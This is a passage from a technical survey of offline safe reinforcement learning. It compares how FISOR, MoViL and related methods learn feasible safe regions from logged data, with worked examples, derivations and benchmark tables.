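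A tolerance above zero helps, but someone has to choose it. Zheng and colleagues use 0.001 in an illustration, but that tolerance still rejects a safe state if the network overestimates its cost by more than 0.001. A larger tolerance allows for more error but also accepts states that lead to violations far in the future, because discounting makes the cost of those violations small.

When the safety signal is yes-or-no, much of the advantage of V_h over a discounted sum of costs comes from its threshold. If a single violation with a cost of 25 lies n steps ahead, the discounted cost is 25γ^n. Accepting states where this cost is at most 1 would give almost exactly the same set as the test V_h ≤ 0. When h is graded, V_h also measures how close the system will come to a violation, whereas the discounted cost is zero for every trajectory without one.

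Hsu and colleagues compared the summed and maximum-based versions on a simulated point that moves upward at constant speed, can only steer sideways, and must reach a target box without hitting obstacles. The summed version found a good region only if the collision penalty was well chosen, and even then its paths often passed close to obstacles. When two thin obstacles blocked the way, it failed to steer around them from the central area. The maximum-based version was right for nearly all starting points.

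Zheng and colleagues tested the choice offline by having FISOR identify the feasible region with a cost value instead of the safety value. The normalized return fell on all eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, from an average of 0.39 to −0.03. On CarRun, a running task with a simulated car, it fell from 0.73 to −0.33. They attribute the drop to errors in the cost value, which made the estimated infeasible region far too large and the policy overcautious. But these errors did not make the policy reliably safer. On two of the tasks, the cost-value version broke the cost limit, with normalized costs of 5.12 and 2.16, compared with 0.55 and 0.11 for the original.

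## Fitting the safety value function to logged data

The discounted recursion gives a training target for each logged transition, but the target depends on the lowest Q_h over all actions in the next state, and the log usually shows the outcome of only one action there. In FISOR, Zheng and colleagues therefore train a second network, V_h(s), alongside Q_h(s, a). V_h(s) is trained to approximate the lowest Q_h among the actions that the log supports, and they use it in the target.

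### The training loop

The designer first assigns a value h(s) to every logged state. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of logged transitions (s, a, s′) and compute the target y = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), V_h(s′)} for each.
2. Adjust Q_h to reduce the squared error (y − Q_h(s, a))².
3. Adjust V_h(s) toward the low end of the Q_h values of logged actions, using a lopsided loss.

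For example, suppose the log contains a transition in which the car coasts from 30 m to 20 m at 10 m/s. Here h(s) = −30 and the correct V_h(s′) is +5. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.01 · (−30) + 0.99 · 5 = 4.65, close to the exact value of +5.

None of these steps involves a policy or evaluates Q_h at an action outside the log. The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and a million training steps take about 45 minutes on one graphics card. To keep the targets steady, FISOR maintains a copy of the trained weights that moves 0.1 percent of the way toward the current weights at each step.

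### Why searching all actions makes states look safe

Replacing V_h with a search for the action with the lowest Q_h(s′, a′) can make an infeasible state look feasible, even if the network's errors average out to zero. Suppose every available action has a true Q_h of +3, so the state is infeasible, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of 10 estimates then averages about −0.1, and the lowest of 100 averages −2, so a more thorough search makes the state look safer.

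As this mistake spreads to earlier states, it cannot grow without limit, because the target is never below h(s), whereas overestimated rewards have no such bound. But the classification depends only on the sign of the value, which a small error can change.

One remedy is to learn a model of the behavior policy and search only among actions the policy could have taken, but errors in that model would let some unsupported actions back into the search. Zheng and colleagues avoid the extra model by adapting a method that Kostrikov, Nair and Levine developed for rewards in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021).

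### Approximating a minimum with a lopsided loss

Ordinary regression finds a mean because errors above and below the estimate count equally. *Expectile regression* weights them unequally. Kostrikov and colleagues give more weight to values above the estimate, which pushes it toward the highest logged value. FISOR reverses the weights. With u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s), its loss is

L(u) = |τ − 1(u > 0)| · u²,

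where 1(u > 0) is 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise, and τ lies between 0.5 and 1. A logged action that is safer than V_h has a negative u and a weight of τ. A more dangerous one has a weight of 1 − τ. At τ = 0.9, a safer action therefore pulls V_h down nine times as hard as an equally distant dangerous one pulls it up. V_h settles where the two pulls balance:

τ · (average amount by which Q_h falls below V_h) = (1 − τ) · (average amount by which Q_h exceeds V_h).

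Both averages run over all logged actions and count zero for actions on the other side.

For the car at 30 m and 10 m/s, the exact Q_h is +5 for coasting, −0.25 for braking at 1 m/s² and −5 for braking at 2 m/s². If the log contains the three actions equally often, ordinary regression gives their mean, −0.08. The reversed loss gives −3.66 at τ = 0.9 and −4.85 at τ = 0.99. As τ approaches 1, V_h approaches −5, the minimum over the logged actions. If the log contained no braking at 2 m/s², the loss would not move V_h toward the value of that action.

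With continuous states, a log rarely contains the same state twice, so a literal minimum over the actions logged in a state would usually cover only one action. Regression avoids this because the network gives similar outputs for similar states, which pools their actions. Pooling can also cause errors, because similar states can differ in safety. For example, cars at 26 m and 24 m are in similar states, but at 10 m/s only the first can stop in time.

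FISOR adds another safeguard by training two Q_h networks and using the larger of their estimates. Reward learners often take the smaller of two estimates for the same reason, to avoid relying on an error that makes an action look better than it is. If each network wrongly gave an unsafe action a negative value 20 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, both would do so 4 percent of the time. In practice the benefit is smaller, because both networks learn from the same log and gaps in it affect both.

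### Choosing h when the log records distances

If the log records distances, h can be a signed distance, which is negative outside an obstacle and positive inside it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) constructs one for a car that must swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road. The car must neither hit the obstacle nor skid, so the paper uses two margins. The first treats the car and the obstacle as rectangles and measures the gap or overlap between them. The second measures how far the car is from losing stability, based on its speed and tire grip.

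The margins have different units, so Jiang and colleagues divide each by a typical size and combine them with a smooth version of the maximum:

h = (1/κ) · log(exp(κ · h₁) + exp(κ · h₂)).

This conservative approximation exceeds the true maximum by at most 0.69/κ, so a state that narrowly satisfies both rules can have a positive h. A larger κ reduces the error but makes h change more abruptly where one margin overtakes the other.

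Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a production car. After mirroring and shifting the recordings, Jiang and colleagues had about 4.4 million transitions, and around 35 percent of the trajectories contained a collision. They trained with γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.8, and weighted each sample by 1/(|V_h| + ε), where ε is a small constant, to concentrate on states near the boundary. However, this also gives little weight to infeasible states that the network wrongly rates as clearly safe, because |V_h| is large there.

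The learned unsafe region extended further in front of the obstacle as speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s, as it should. Jiang and colleagues had no exact region to compare it with, but they tested its usefulness by training driving policies in simulation. Over ten random seeds, every policy avoided the obstacle. Policies penalized using V_h reached the target in 90 or 100 percent of runs, depending on the training algorithm, compared with 70 percent for policies penalized using the current h.

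### Choosing h when the log records only costs

On the DSRL logs, FISOR sets h to −1 for safe states and to a positive number M for unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues chose M = 25 for all 26 benchmark tasks because training worked best when the average predicted V_h was near zero. This rule is convenient offline because a designer can monitor the average without running the policy. Keswani and colleagues reuse the same labels, γ (0.99) and τ (0.9).

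However, the rule has no safety justification, and its result depends on the mix of trajectories in the log. If V_h is 25 in about 4 percent of states and −1 in the rest, its average is near zero. If safe trajectories were added until that share fell to 1 percent, the rule would give M = 99. The system and its exact feasible region would not change, but the learned region could, because M affects two errors that work in opposite directions.

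### Dangers too distant to register

The first error comes from discounting, which makes infeasible states look feasible if the violation is far enough away. When a violation is unavoidable in k steps, V_h = −1 + (M + 1)γ^k. With FISOR's published settings, M = 25 and γ = 0.99, V_h is negative if the violation is more than 324 steps away. By the time V_h turns positive, no action can prevent the violation.

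The limit matters little for most benchmark tasks. A car that can no longer stop usually hits something within seconds, or a few dozen steps at ten steps per second. Zheng and colleagues used M = 1 in a separate imitation test on three MetaDrive tasks, and FISOR still learned to avoid unsafe outcomes. The limit matters more for slow systems, such as a heavy ship or a furnace, where a violation may become unavoidable long before it happens. The designer should compare that delay with the limit.

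### Safe actions outvoted by dangerous ones

The second error makes feasible states look infeasible. Suppose that a share p of the actions logged in a state leads to a violation at the next step, while the rest are completely safe. With M = 25 and γ = 0.99, the dangerous actions have Q_h = −1 + 26 · 0.99 = 24.74 and the safe ones have Q_h = −1. At V_h = 0, the two pulls balance when

τ · (1 − p) · 1 = (1 − τ) · p · 24.74.

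For τ = 0.9, this gives p = 0.27. If more than about 27 percent of the logged actions are dangerous, V_h is positive and the learner classifies the state as infeasible, even if most drivers in the log got through it safely. Raising τ to 0.99 moves the threshold to 80 percent.

The size of M matters because the loss squares the errors, so a dangerous action at 24.74 pulls much harder than a safe one at −1. A larger M therefore detects more distant violations but tolerates fewer dangerous actions:

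| h in unsafe states (M) | Furthest unavoidable violation detected | Tolerated share of dangerous actions, τ = 0.9 | Tolerated share, τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 steps | 90% | 99% |
| 25 | 324 steps | 27% | 80% |
| 100 | 459 steps | 8% | 50% |

These shares assume a single dangerous moment. Consider instead a long, narrow corridor in which, at every step, a share p of the logged actions hits the wall and the rest lead to another state just like the current one. V_h is now slightly too high in every state, and each overestimate raises the target for the state before it. Requiring V_h to be the same all along the corridor gives

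τ · (1 − p) · 0.01 · (V_h + 1) = (1 − τ) · p · (24.74 − V_h).

V_h then becomes positive once p exceeds about 0.4 percent at τ = 0.9, or 3.8 percent at τ = 0.99. Increasing γ to 0.999 would extend the detection limit to about 3,250 steps but would also lower the corridor's threshold at τ = 0.9 to about 0.04 percent.

The corridor is an extreme case, because most logs also contain actions that lead away from danger. Still, the calculation shows that even a learner with no network error can reject a state in which almost every logged action was safe. This may explain some of FISOR's low returns, although its published experiments do not isolate the effect.

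### Why τ cannot simply be close to 1

A higher τ reduces this excess caution but also makes V_h more sensitive to noise. Suppose that all logged actions in a state have the same true Q_h, which is therefore the correct V_h, and that the network's estimates have normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The reversed loss then puts V_h about 0.86σ too low at τ = 0.9 and 1.72σ too low at τ = 0.99. With σ = 2, a state whose true value is +1 would have a V_h of −0.7 at τ = 0.9 and count as feasible.

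Taking the larger of two Q_h estimates counteracts this. If their errors are independent, the larger one averages 0.56σ above the true value, which offsets most of the shift at τ = 0.9 but much less of it at τ = 0.99.

Random dynamics cause a related problem. The exact recursion of Jiang and colleagues takes the worst case over all disturbances, but their training target uses only the next state recorded in the log. Squared-error regression then averages over the logged disturbances, so M also determines how much risk the learner accepts. With M = 25, an action that leads to a violation at the next step with probability q, and is otherwise safe, has an average Q_h of −1 + 25.74q. It counts as safe if q is below about 3.9 percent. With M = 1, that threshold rises to about 50 percent.

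A flexible network may memorize individual transitions instead of averaging over the repeated outcomes of an action. Suppose that a gust of wind pushes a drone into a wall half the time, whatever the drone does. Averaging gives Q_h = 11.87, which correctly marks the state as infeasible. A network that has memorized the log assigns −1 to the transitions without a collision and 24.74 to the others, as if better actions had prevented the collisions. V_h is then +1.6 at τ = 0.9, but −0.7 at τ = 0.99, which wrongly marks the state as feasible.

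### FISOR's test on a small navigation task

Zheng and colleagues checked the method on a simulated agent that must reach a goal without entering either of two circular hazards. The state consists of the agent's position, speed and heading, and the actions change its speed and heading. They set h to the hazard radius minus the distance to the nearer hazard center. (One sentence in their appendix gives the sign the wrong way round, but the formula is correct.)

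Half of the 100,000 transitions in the log came from a policy fully trained with DRPO, an online safe-learning algorithm, and half came from a randomly initialized policy. To find the reference region, Zheng and colleagues simulated what they considered the safest response from each state, which was to brake as hard as possible while turning away from the hazards as sharply as possible. They counted a state as feasible if the agent did not collide.

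In Zheng and colleagues' plots, the learned region closely matches the reference, while a region based on a cost value with a threshold of 0.001 wrongly excludes a large area. They give no error rates for this task. Wang and Zhang found that FISOR excluded 5.5 percent of the safe states on a Dubins car and admitted no unsafe ones.

The navigation task is an easy test in two respects. The random policy tried many different actions, so the log probably contained a good evasive action in most places. A log from careful human operators would be less likely to contain one. The task also used a signed distance for h, so it does not test the −1 and 25 labels used for the benchmark results. Zheng and colleagues published the code, the data for this task and a script that plots the learned region, so others can repeat the test with different labels.

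When Zheng and colleagues varied τ on the same task, smaller values produced a smaller, more conservative region, as expected. They consider this acceptable because a region that is too small still tends to produce safe policies. On a benchmark task in which a car pushes an object, a larger τ made the policy more aggressive but had little effect on whether it met the cost limit. They used τ = 0.9 for every task.

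### Signs of a bad fit

Some errors in a learned V_h can be detected without knowing the true feasible region. An exact V_h(s) is never below h(s), and with the binary labels it must lie between −1 and 25. Keswani and colleagues recorded V_h in the states their trained policy visited on two tasks. On DroneRun, 38.6 percent of the values were at or below the lower bound of −1. On Hopper, a hopping robot with a speed limit, 39.2 percent were at or above −0.1, where even a small error could change the classification. The policy's reported cost on Hopper was nevertheless zero.

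A second sign is a state with V_h above zero in which the log contains an action with Q_h at or below zero. Exact values cannot contradict each other this way, because V_h is the minimum of Q_h. On one task, Keswani and colleagues found this contradiction in fewer than 5 percent of transitions throughout training. They suggest that approximation errors in the networks can cause it, but a τ below 1 also causes it. If 30 percent of the logged actions are dangerous and the rest are safe, V_h is positive at τ = 0.9 even when both networks fit their losses perfectly. A high rate of contradictions may therefore mean that τ is too low or M too high, in which case a larger network would not help.

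Held-out trajectories provide another check. If a logged trajectory continues for 300 steps without a violation, and the dynamics are deterministic, its first state permits at least 300 safe steps, so a positive V_h there is probably a false alarm. A logged violation doesn't show that the first state was infeasible, because the driver may have been able to avoid it. No such check works on a log without violations, because h is −1 everywhere and a perfect fit classifies every state as feasible. For this reason, *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) treats limited violation data as a separate problem.

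The most direct check requires running the policy. Keswani and colleagues recorded whether Q_h had classified each executed action as feasible, then looked at whether a violation followed later in the episode:

| Task | Steps before or at a violation that Q_h classified as feasible | Steps with no later violation that Q_h classified as infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% |
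| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| SwimmerVelocity | no violations | 20.3% |
| AntVelocity | no violations | 9.2% |

Not all of these are errors in Q_h. An action can be feasible when the policy takes it and still precede a violation if the policy makes a mistake later. An action classified as infeasible may have no recorded violation after it because the episode ended first. Still, a low average cost is weak evidence that the learned region is accurate, because on the three tasks with violations, the policy met its cost limit even though Q_h missed between an eighth and a quarter of the steps that led to a violation.

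## Learning the safe set as a series of yes-or-no classifications

FISOR fits a single discounted number to represent dangers at every distance, which causes much of its bias. Wang and Zhang's method, Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), replaces that number with a series of classifiers. The first identifies the states from which a controller can stay safe for one step, the second for two steps, and so on. MoViL uses each classifier's output to label the data for the next.

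### Removing states layer by layer

MoViL follows Saint-Pierre's set algorithm. K_0 contains all states that satisfy the rule. Pre(K) contains every state with an action that is certain to lead into K. Each layer is then

K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k),

so K_k contains the states from which some policy can stay safe for k more steps.

Suppose a car moves toward a wall along a line of cells. At each step it either keeps its speed or lowers it by 1, then moves that number of cells. It crashes if it has fewer free cells ahead than it must move. The table shows how many free cells each layer requires:

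| Speed | K_0 | K_1 | K_2 | K_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

At speed 4 with five free cells, the car can survive two steps by braking but crashes on the third, so the third layer is the first to remove this state, and a fourth layer removes no more states.

With finitely many states, the sets stop shrinking after a finite number of layers, as Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993) note in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case*. With continuous states, they may shrink forever, but they converge to the viability kernel under the conditions given earlier. One of those conditions is that the set of actions is bounded. To see why it is needed, suppose the first action sets a timer to any whole number of steps, and a violation occurs when the timer runs out. For every k there is a timer longer than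 k, so the starting state stays in the set at every layer, even though every choice eventually leads to a violation.

Before the layers reach their limit, layer k may still contain states from which a violation is unavoidable but more than k steps away. MoViL stops adding layers when the share of validation states that pass every layer has almost stopped falling. On the DSRL tasks, it uses between 20 and 100 layers. Based on the episode lengths in *GAS* (2026), 100 layers cover a whole episode of BallRun but only a fifth of the 500 steps in AntCircle. This is enough if unavoidable violations happen quickly, but the rule may stop too early when they take many steps to develop. With the settings of the Dubins car test described below, it would treat a set as converged even if the set lost 0.05 percent of the states at every layer.

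### Training one layer from the log

Each layer takes four steps:

1. Label a logged transition 1 if it causes no violation and its next state is in the previous layer's set, and 0 otherwise.
2. Train a network H_k to predict this label from the state alone. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, with weight τ on positive labels and 1 − τ on negative ones.
3. Convert the network's output into a probability p̂_k(s), using trajectories held out from training.
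4. Keep a state if it was in the previous set and p̂_k(s) is at least p_min. Also keep every recorded state that the log shows was followed by k steps without a violation.

Because H_k does not take the action as input, p̂_k(s) estimates how often the behavior policy moves from s into the previous set. If the dynamics are deterministic, any probability above zero means some action leads from s into that set. But a network rarely outputs exactly zero, so Wang and Zhang require p̂_k(s) to be at least p_min = 0.1.

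In the Dubins car test, τ is 0.995, so a positive label counts 199 times as much as a negative one. If 10 percent of the labels in a state are positive, H_k converges to about 0.96. The third step corrects this distortion by subtracting log(τ/(1 − τ)) from the log-odds of H_k and adding an offset fitted on the held-out data. With perfect training, τ would therefore not affect the set. It only influences which errors an imperfect network makes, whereas in FISOR it moves the boundary itself.

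Yes-or-no labels also keep caution from accumulating over many steps. In the long corridor of the previous section, FISOR at τ = 0.9 rejects every state once more than about 0.4 percent of the logged actions hit the wall. MoViL with exact probabilities would accept those states as safe until that share exceeded 90 percent.

### Why wrong exclusions spread

A state that MoViL removes can never return, because each new set lies inside the previous one. Removing a state also changes the labels of transitions into it from 1 to 0. If the network wrongly removes speed 3 with three free cells in the example above, the next layer also removes speed 4 with six free cells, because a car there can survive only by braking into the removed state. The layer after that removes speed 5 with ten free cells, and the error keeps spreading to higher speeds.

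Every layer tests a wrongly kept state again. Under deterministic dynamics, if every state in a group has a violation-free transition to another state in the group, all of them are viable, so they cannot keep each other in the set by mistake. A wrongly kept state therefore stays in the set only if the network keeps making errors. This can happen where data are missing, because every layer learns from the same log.

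Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study an undiscounted yes-or-no recursion for deterministic systems with finitely many actions. The recursion has many solutions, and every one except "all states are unsafe" describes a set in which a controller can stay safe forever. To avoid that exception, they train on state-action pairs already known to be safe. In their test, the agent learned by interaction, and the known safe pairs were close to the upright position of a pendulum.

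MoViL instead takes its known-safe states from the log, using the second rule in step 4. Wang and Zhang call these states *witnesses*. With deterministic dynamics, a recorded run of k safe steps proves that its first state belongs in K_k, whatever the network predicts. This proof is available only for recorded states with at least k steps left in their trajectory.

### What the recovery theorem assumes

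Wang and Zhang prove that MoViL can recover a set C of safe states from logged data if three assumptions hold. The dynamics are deterministic. In every state of C, the behavior policy has a probability of at least α of staying in C without a violation. Finally, at every layer and for every state still in the set, p̂_k is at most ε₋ too low and at most ε₊ too high. If

ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

then every learned set contains C and lies inside the exact K_k.

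A state in C has a true probability of at least α, so its estimate is at least α − ε₋ and it passes the threshold. A state outside K_k has no action into the previous learned set, so its true probability is zero, its estimate is at most ε₊, and it fails. For example, with p_min = 0.1 and α = 0.15, the proof holds if the estimates are at most 0.05 too low and less than 0.1 too high.

The second half of this argument fails when outcomes are random. For the drone that wind pushes into a wall half the time, the label is positive half the time, so MoViL keeps the state at every layer even though no policy is safe there. The threshold gives the same result whether every logged action works half the time or half of them always work.

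The condition on α is hardest to meet at the edge of the feasible region. In *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability*, Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2018) consider systems whose rate of change depends linearly on the control, as in the braking car. The best control for these systems is at its upper or lower limit, and a controller needs it only at the boundary of the feasible region, so a log may contain very few such actions.

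Suppose drivers choose their braking uniformly between 0 and 2 m/s². With p_min = 0.1, a state stays in the set only if the hardest tenth of their braking, from 1.8 to 2 m/s², keeps the car in the set. Even with exact probabilities, MoViL therefore learns the safe region for a car that can brake at no more than 1.8 m/s². Ignoring witnesses, MoViL requires a stopping distance of 27.8 m at 10 m/s, instead of the 25 m needed with full braking. If one logged action in ten were full braking, MoViL could recover the exact region.

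The accuracy condition must hold in every remaining state, including those that never appear in the log. The fitted offset is a single number, so it corrects the average error on held-out data but not the errors in individual states. A designer also cannot measure α without knowing C. The theorem gives conditions under which the method works, but it does not certify a particular trained network.

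### The Dubins car test

Wang and Zhang compared MoViL with a grid solution for a Dubins car that must avoid a circular obstacle of radius 0.8. The car moves at speed 1 and can turn at up to 1 radian per second, with a new steering command every 0.1 seconds. MoViL and FISOR learned from the same 200,000 transitions.

The third method tested was El-Hajj and colleagues' solver, which uses a discount that preserves the sign of the safety value. It uses the known dynamics to simulate a set of possible actions from each sampled state, then fits a network to the resulting targets. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that the exact update and its discretized version converge, but leave open whether the method still converges when a network replaces the exact values.

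Overlap in the table is the number of states that both the method and the grid classify as safe, divided by the number that at least one of them classifies as safe. The figures are averages over three runs on 60,000 test states, half of them sampled around the obstacle.

| Method | Overlap with grid solution | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
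| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
| Solver with known dynamics | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 50 minutes |

MoViL's lead over the solver is about the size of the variation between its own runs, so the two are practically equal in accuracy, even though MoViL did not use the dynamics. The states FISOR wrongly rejects limit its movement somewhat but would not lead it into danger. Under a hard constraint, MoViL's 0.42 percent error may be more serious. FISOR also ran with its published settings, and a higher τ might have made it less conservative.

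MoViL has an important advantage in this test because the log's steering commands were either uniformly random or at the limits, so the log contained many of the extreme actions that the α condition needs. The test also involves only short horizons. A car heading straight for the obstacle can still turn away at a distance of 0.7 from its edge, and if it starts closer than that, it crashes within about a second, or ten steps. Accordingly, MoViL's overlap exceeded 99 percent by layer 8 and leveled off around layer 10.

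The solver's discount does little harm over one second. But at the rate of 1 per second used by El-Hajj and colleagues, it would multiply the magnitude of a violation ten seconds ahead by 0.00005, so a small network error could change the sign. MoViL's labels remain 0 and 1 at any horizon, but the Dubins car results do not show whether MoViL stays accurate over hundreds of layers.

### Checking actions at deployment

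A controller cannot choose an action using the state classifiers alone, so after the last layer MoViL trains two more networks to predict, from a state and an action, whether the transition will avoid a violation and end in the second-to-last learned set. The lower of the two predictions is the action's safety score. Unlike Q_h, this score is a probability, and higher means safer. An action passes if it scores at least 0.99, which would exclude the drone's 50 percent gamble.

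The actions come from a separate policy that imitates good trajectories. To select these, Wang and Zhang discard trajectories with a total cost above 10 and keep the 20 percent of the rest with the highest returns. At each step, the controller takes the policy's average action if it passes. Otherwise, it compares that action with nine randomly perturbed versions and takes whichever of the ten has the lowest predicted cost.

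The fallback is the weakest part of the design. It does not check whether the chosen action passes, and if the only safe action is far from the policy's average, all ten candidates may be far from it. Its cost estimate assumes that the behavior policy takes over after that action. The estimate also uses a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a violation 50 steps ahead has about 8 percent of its full weight.

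### Results on 17 DSRL tasks

Wang and Zhang tested MoViL on eight Bullet-Safety-Gym and nine MetaDrive tasks, with 60 episodes per task and a cost limit of 10, twice the limit that Zheng and colleagues used for FISOR in these simulators. The comparison included CDT and two recent methods, LSPC and GSCO, which build safety into policies based on generative models.

| Method | Bullet return | Bullet cost | MetaDrive return | MetaDrive cost | Tasks over the limit |
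|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0 |
| GSCO | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0 |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1 |
| LSPC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 8 |
| CDT | 0.73 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 1.18 | 11 |

MoViL had the best combination of return and cost, but it did not eliminate violations. Its reported cost was 0.00 on five tasks but 0.11 on CarCircle, which corresponds to an average cost of about 1 per episode. The MetaDrive logs may suit it well because Liu and colleagues recorded them with simulated drivers of varying aggressiveness, so many situations probably appear with both careful and reckless actions.

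Wang and Zhang removed the safety check on the Bullet tasks to see what it contributes. The imitation policy alone had the highest return and an average cost about at the limit, so much of the method's safety comes from choosing good trajectories. Always taking the action with the lowest predicted cost reduced violations somewhat but lost a lot of return. The full method had a lower cost than either.

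Removing the probability calibration raised the constraint cost and left the return about the same. Without witness protection, the cost rose further and the return fell. Wrongly excluding safe states leads to more violations, probably because the controller then rejects more good actions and relies more often on the fallback.

The best p_min depended on the task. On DroneCircle, raising it from 0.005 to 0.2 greatly reduced the cost but also the return, and at 0.3 the cost rose again. On a MetaDrive task, changing it had little effect. Wang and Zhang chose 0.1 as a compromise based on how the policies performed in simulation, a test that a designer with only logged data could not run.

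They also trained the safety networks on as little as 25 percent of the data, and the return and cost changed little on three tasks. But the imitation policy and the cost estimate still came from the full log, so this does not show that the whole method can work with a quarter of the data.

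## Setting different goals for feasible and infeasible states

A policy that only follows the safety value is a poor controller because it takes the action with the lowest Q_h in every state. The braking car would brake fully even 300 m from the wall. It needs to brake that hard only at the edge of the feasible region, so elsewhere in that region the controller can pursue reward. In infeasible states, by contrast, no policy can meet the hard constraint.

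The usual approach is to split the objective by the sign of V_h. In states where V_h is at most zero, the policy maximizes return while staying feasible. Where V_h is positive, it minimizes the worst future violation, regardless of reward.

### A separate price for safety in every state

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed this split for agents that learn by interaction. Let V_r^π(s) be the expected return of policy π from state s, V_h^π(s) the worst value of h that π meets, and S_f the feasible region. The problem is

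max over π: E[V_r^π(s) · 1(s in S_f) − V_h^π(s) · 1(s not in S_f)],

subject to V_h^π(s) ≤ 0 for every feasible starting state.

The agent does not know S_f in advance, so Yu and colleagues give every state its own multiplier λ(s) and solve

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0: E[−V_r^π(s) + λ(s) · V_h^π(s)].

Where the policy is safe by some margin, V_h^π is negative, so λ falls to zero and only reward affects the objective. In an infeasible state, V_h^π stays positive under every policy and λ would rise forever, so the algorithm caps it. Yu and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the solution of the split problem as the cap goes to infinity, provided both problems have a unique optimum. With a cap of 100, the objective still favors one more unit of violation in an infeasible state if that earns more than 100 units of return.

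They also prove convergence to a locally optimal policy for finitely many states and actions, with the fastest updates for the values and the slowest for the multiplier. In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5. The trained policy committed no violations and tracked the circle accurately within those limits. But the agent explored the boundary of the feasible region, which caused more violations early in training.

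An offline learner cannot run this procedure directly on a log. V_h^π describes the current policy, so its training target requires Q_h for the actions that policy selects, and the log may contain none of them. The policy, the two values and the multiplier also change together, which Zheng and colleagues say causes severe instability.

### FISOR's three implications

FISOR removes this coupling by learning values that do not depend on the policy in training. V_h* and Q_h* belong to the safest policy. V_r* and Q_r* belong to the policy with the highest return, ignoring safety. Two *advantages* then compare actions within a state:

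- A_r*(s, a) = Q_r*(s, a) − V_r*(s) is zero for the action with the highest return and negative for all others.
- A_h*(s, a) = Q_h*(s, a) − V_h*(s) is zero for the safest action and positive for more dangerous ones.

Lemma 1 of Zheng and colleagues replaces each part of the split objective with a condition on single actions:

| Purpose | Condition on actions | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Return | π maximizes the average A_r*(s, a) | π maximizes E[V_r^π(s)] |
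| Recovery | π maximizes the average −A_h*(s, a) | π maximizes E[−V_h^π(s)] |
| Staying feasible | π takes only actions with Q_h*(s, a) ≤ 0 | V_h^π(s) ≤ 0 |

Each implication holds on its own for exact values, deterministic dynamics and a policy that meets the condition in every state it visits. An action with Q_h* ≤ 0 leads to a feasible state, which has another such action, and so on. Always taking the safest action keeps V_h* from rising along the trajectory. The return implication rests on a known identity:

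return of π = highest possible return + expected discounted sum of A_r* along π's own trajectories.

An unrestricted policy can make every term in that sum zero. But in feasible states, FISOR maximizes A_r* only over actions with Q_h* ≤ 0, and the proof does not cover maximization under this restriction. If the restriction rules out the best action, every remaining action may have a negative advantage. Choosing the action with the least negative advantage at each step does not necessarily minimize the total loss, because each choice also affects later losses.

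### A safe agent that never arrives

Consider a grid of six cells:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | **Hazard** | **Goal** |

At each step the agent moves to a neighboring cell or waits. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. Ignoring safety, the agent should cross the hazard, which makes the start worth 9. Its options there are:

| Action | Q_r* | A_r* | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
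| Right, into the hazard | 9 | 0 | no |
| Wait | 8.1 | −0.9 | yes |
| Up, to begin the detour | 7.29 | −1.71 | yes |

Waiting scores higher than the detour because Q_r* is computed as if the agent will cross the hazard on the next step. But the agent faces the same three options on the next step, so it waits again. Each wait loses 0.9, and these losses add up to 9 after discounting, which leaves a return of 0. The detour loses 1.71 once and returns 7.29. Removing the option to wait would not always help, because if the hazard were two cells tall, the agent would move up one cell and come straight back.

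FISOR's actual policy chooses actions at random, favoring those that are common in the log, so it would eventually leave the start. The problem also arises only if the log includes crossings of the hazard, because FISOR's reward values use only logged actions. A log without crossings would give the right reward values but would contain no evidence that the hazard is dangerous.

FISOR's normalized return was close to zero on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a car must reach goals or buttons among hazards (−0.02 on CarButton1, 0.01 on CarButton2 and 0.06 on CarGoal2). Either stalling or a learned feasible region that is too small would produce such scores, and no published test distinguishes between these explanations.

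### Keeping unsafe shortcuts out of the reward values

The remedy is to train the reward values only through safe transitions:

Q_r(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max of Q_r(s′, a′) over actions a′ with Q_h*(s′, a′) ≤ 0.

The start now has a value of 7.29 and waiting there has a value of 6.56, so the agent takes the detour. If the safety values are exact, this recursion gives the highest return possible without leaving the feasible region, because it describes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with fewer actions. Offline, the learner can exclude logged actions with positive Q_h from the loss for V_r.

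Wang and Zhang point to a 2026 method by Choudhury, Brahmanage and colleagues that uses a learned safe set in this way to keep unsafe transitions out of the reward values. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) keeps those transitions but lowers their reward values. It requires the average Q_r of unsafe and out-of-distribution actions to stay below a threshold, chosen so that safe actions score higher. This can stop waiting from looking better than it is, but because the limit applies to the average, individual shortcuts can still have a high value.

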